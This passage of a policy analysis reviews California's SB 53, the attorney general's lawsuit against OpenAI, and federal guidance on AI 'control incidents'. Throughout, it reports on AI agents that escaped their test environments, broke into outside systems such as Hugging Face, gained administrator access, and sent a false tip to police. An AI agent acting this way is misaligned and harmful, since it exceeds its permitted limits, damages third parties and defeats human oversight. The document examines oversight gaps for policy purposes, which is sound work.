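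No amendment to SB 53 seems to have passed since. The legislature's session ended on 31 August, ten days after OpenAI's post, according to Mondaq's *California Closes Legislative Session With Significant AI And Privacy Developments*. At another hearing on 28 October, lawmakers questioned AI executives and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards, Leathley (2026) reported in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*.

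Newsom's office replied to critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". From 2027, the law requires a state department to recommend annual updates to its definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which kept the break-in below the threshold.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. That bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. The California State Assembly's analysis called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". Wiener was running for Congress when he criticised the veto, and in July he had told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong. But his claim about audits is plausible, because an auditor who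 did not need OpenAI's permission could have asked what the company did about the irregular activity in May.

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, borrows heavily from California's text but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to handle these reports, where staff can specialise. The shorter deadline helps only if the law covers the incident, and a break-in that injures nobody could be as hard to fit into New York's law as into California's.

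### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not need an incident report to start an investigation. He announced the investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

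The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how carefully it tested dangerous models, and that its testing was a public nuisance. The complaint says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. It also alleges that agents got administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

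The most striking allegation is that OpenAI had admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* notes that this was more than the company had made public and more than outside researchers had found. TechRadar reports that four developers together disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions between July and October, although the article uses a separate tally to put the number at probably more than 80.

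These figures may not count the same things. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stresses that OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. In some, an agent may have taken a small step outside its task. Outsiders cannot tell, because OpenAI allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties.

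OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI developers had found. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. The objection to being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed incidents, but it does not explain why the attorney general should not have the details. OpenAI may fear that a full account would help attackers or competitors, but it could ask for confidential treatment.

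No court has ruled on the unfair competition and public nuisance claims. Neither claim depends on the break-in qualifying as a critical safety incident, so the suit could succeed even if Snow read SB 53 correctly. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state is also asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both named defendants, that penalty would be at most $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI and would matter far less than a court order.

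The public has already learned more from the lawsuit than from the reporting law. But companies have probably noticed that a figure OpenAI gave to the attorney general's office appeared in a public complaint, and some may be more guarded in future. A lawsuit is also a slow way to learn about a hazard, since the figure came out about four months after the break-in.

### Federal guidance on control incidents

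A month before the lawsuit, three federal agencies published guidance for developers on handling such events. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST (the standards body that contains CAISI), the NSA and CISA, lists ten practices, all voluntary.

The agencies define a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break limits its operator set on the task or to protect human oversight. They distinguish control incidents, where an AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, where a computer system or its information is the target.

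The Hugging Face break-in was both a control incident for OpenAI, whose agents exceeded their instructions, and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face, whose systems they entered. The false tip to the Philadelphia police seems to have been only a control incident, because the agent misled people without compromising a computer. Unauthorised payments or movements of machinery could also be control incidents only, and ordinary cyber reporting would miss all such incidents.

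If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so the event is not primarily a control incident. This distinction is close to the one between safety and security, since it depends on whether anybody intended the harm.

That distinction makes sense for research but is hard to apply in an emergency. When a company first sees an agent attacking someone else's computer, it may not know whether the agent has gone wrong or an intruder is directing it. A reporting system therefore has to accept a first report before anyone knows the cause. NIST may also separate the two subjects in its main guidance on incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

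The agencies also define a category that SB 53 lacks, the near miss, which is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

Developers should first tell the organisations that their agents affected, including those whose systems the agents only passed through, and give them timelines and transcripts. They should make any legally required reports to CISA and the police. After that, according to the National Law Review, the agencies invite them to send details of control incidents and near misses to CAISI and the NSA's AI security centre. These reports should explain what the agent did without permission and why, as well as which system it compromised. Finally, developers should inform the public where appropriate.

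The agencies ask developers to notify victims, so the TechRadar article's complaint that the guidance neglects victims is partly unfair. But the guidance is for companies that train and test agents, and it offers little to an organisation that discovers somebody else's agent in its network.

### Would voluntary reports close the gap?

Without voluntary disclosure, the public would know very little about these incidents. OpenAI published its first findings five days after Hugging Face's announcement. Anthropic searched its records for incidents that the victims had not noticed, and AISI disclosed the failure of its own cyber test that summer. None of the three seems to have needed a law to make it act.

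The same record shows how much a company can leave out. OpenAI decided which 18 days the outside investigators could examine. Reuters, not OpenAI, revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. Australia waited 84 days, more than five times SB 53's deadline for reporting a critical safety incident. OpenAI reportedly withheld details even from an attorney general with a subpoena, so CAISI may not learn much by simply asking.

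The choice of recipients is another weakness. CAISI has the expertise to understand a control incident but no power over companies, and the NSA might want to use any unknown flaws that agents discover. But the guidance tells developers to patch or report any flaw an agent exploited before they restart the agent, which lowers the risk of the NSA using such flaws if developers comply.

California therefore had an oversight gap in July 2026. The emergency office was responsible for incidents at frontier developers, but it had no right to a report on this one and no power to act on it. The attorney general could go to court, but only after finding out what had happened. Although the October guidance may bring more information to federal agencies, it does not make any of them responsible for stopping another escape.

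A modest change to SB 53 would do more. The legislature could add a fifth kind of incident, in which an agent leaves its test environment or enters an outside system without permission, even if no one is hurt. The first report could stay confidential while the company and the victims make repairs. The emergency office could then publish a short description that omits the method, so attackers would learn little they could use. The main drawback would be more reports, but a small team could read even 80 from one company.

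SB 53 already lets the emergency office accept a federal guidance document in place of the state's reporting rules if the document's standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose the substitute would break state law by not following it, so this could turn the federal advice into a duty. But a document that only invites reports may not count as equivalent, and a developer that wanted to report less would stay with California's higher threshold.
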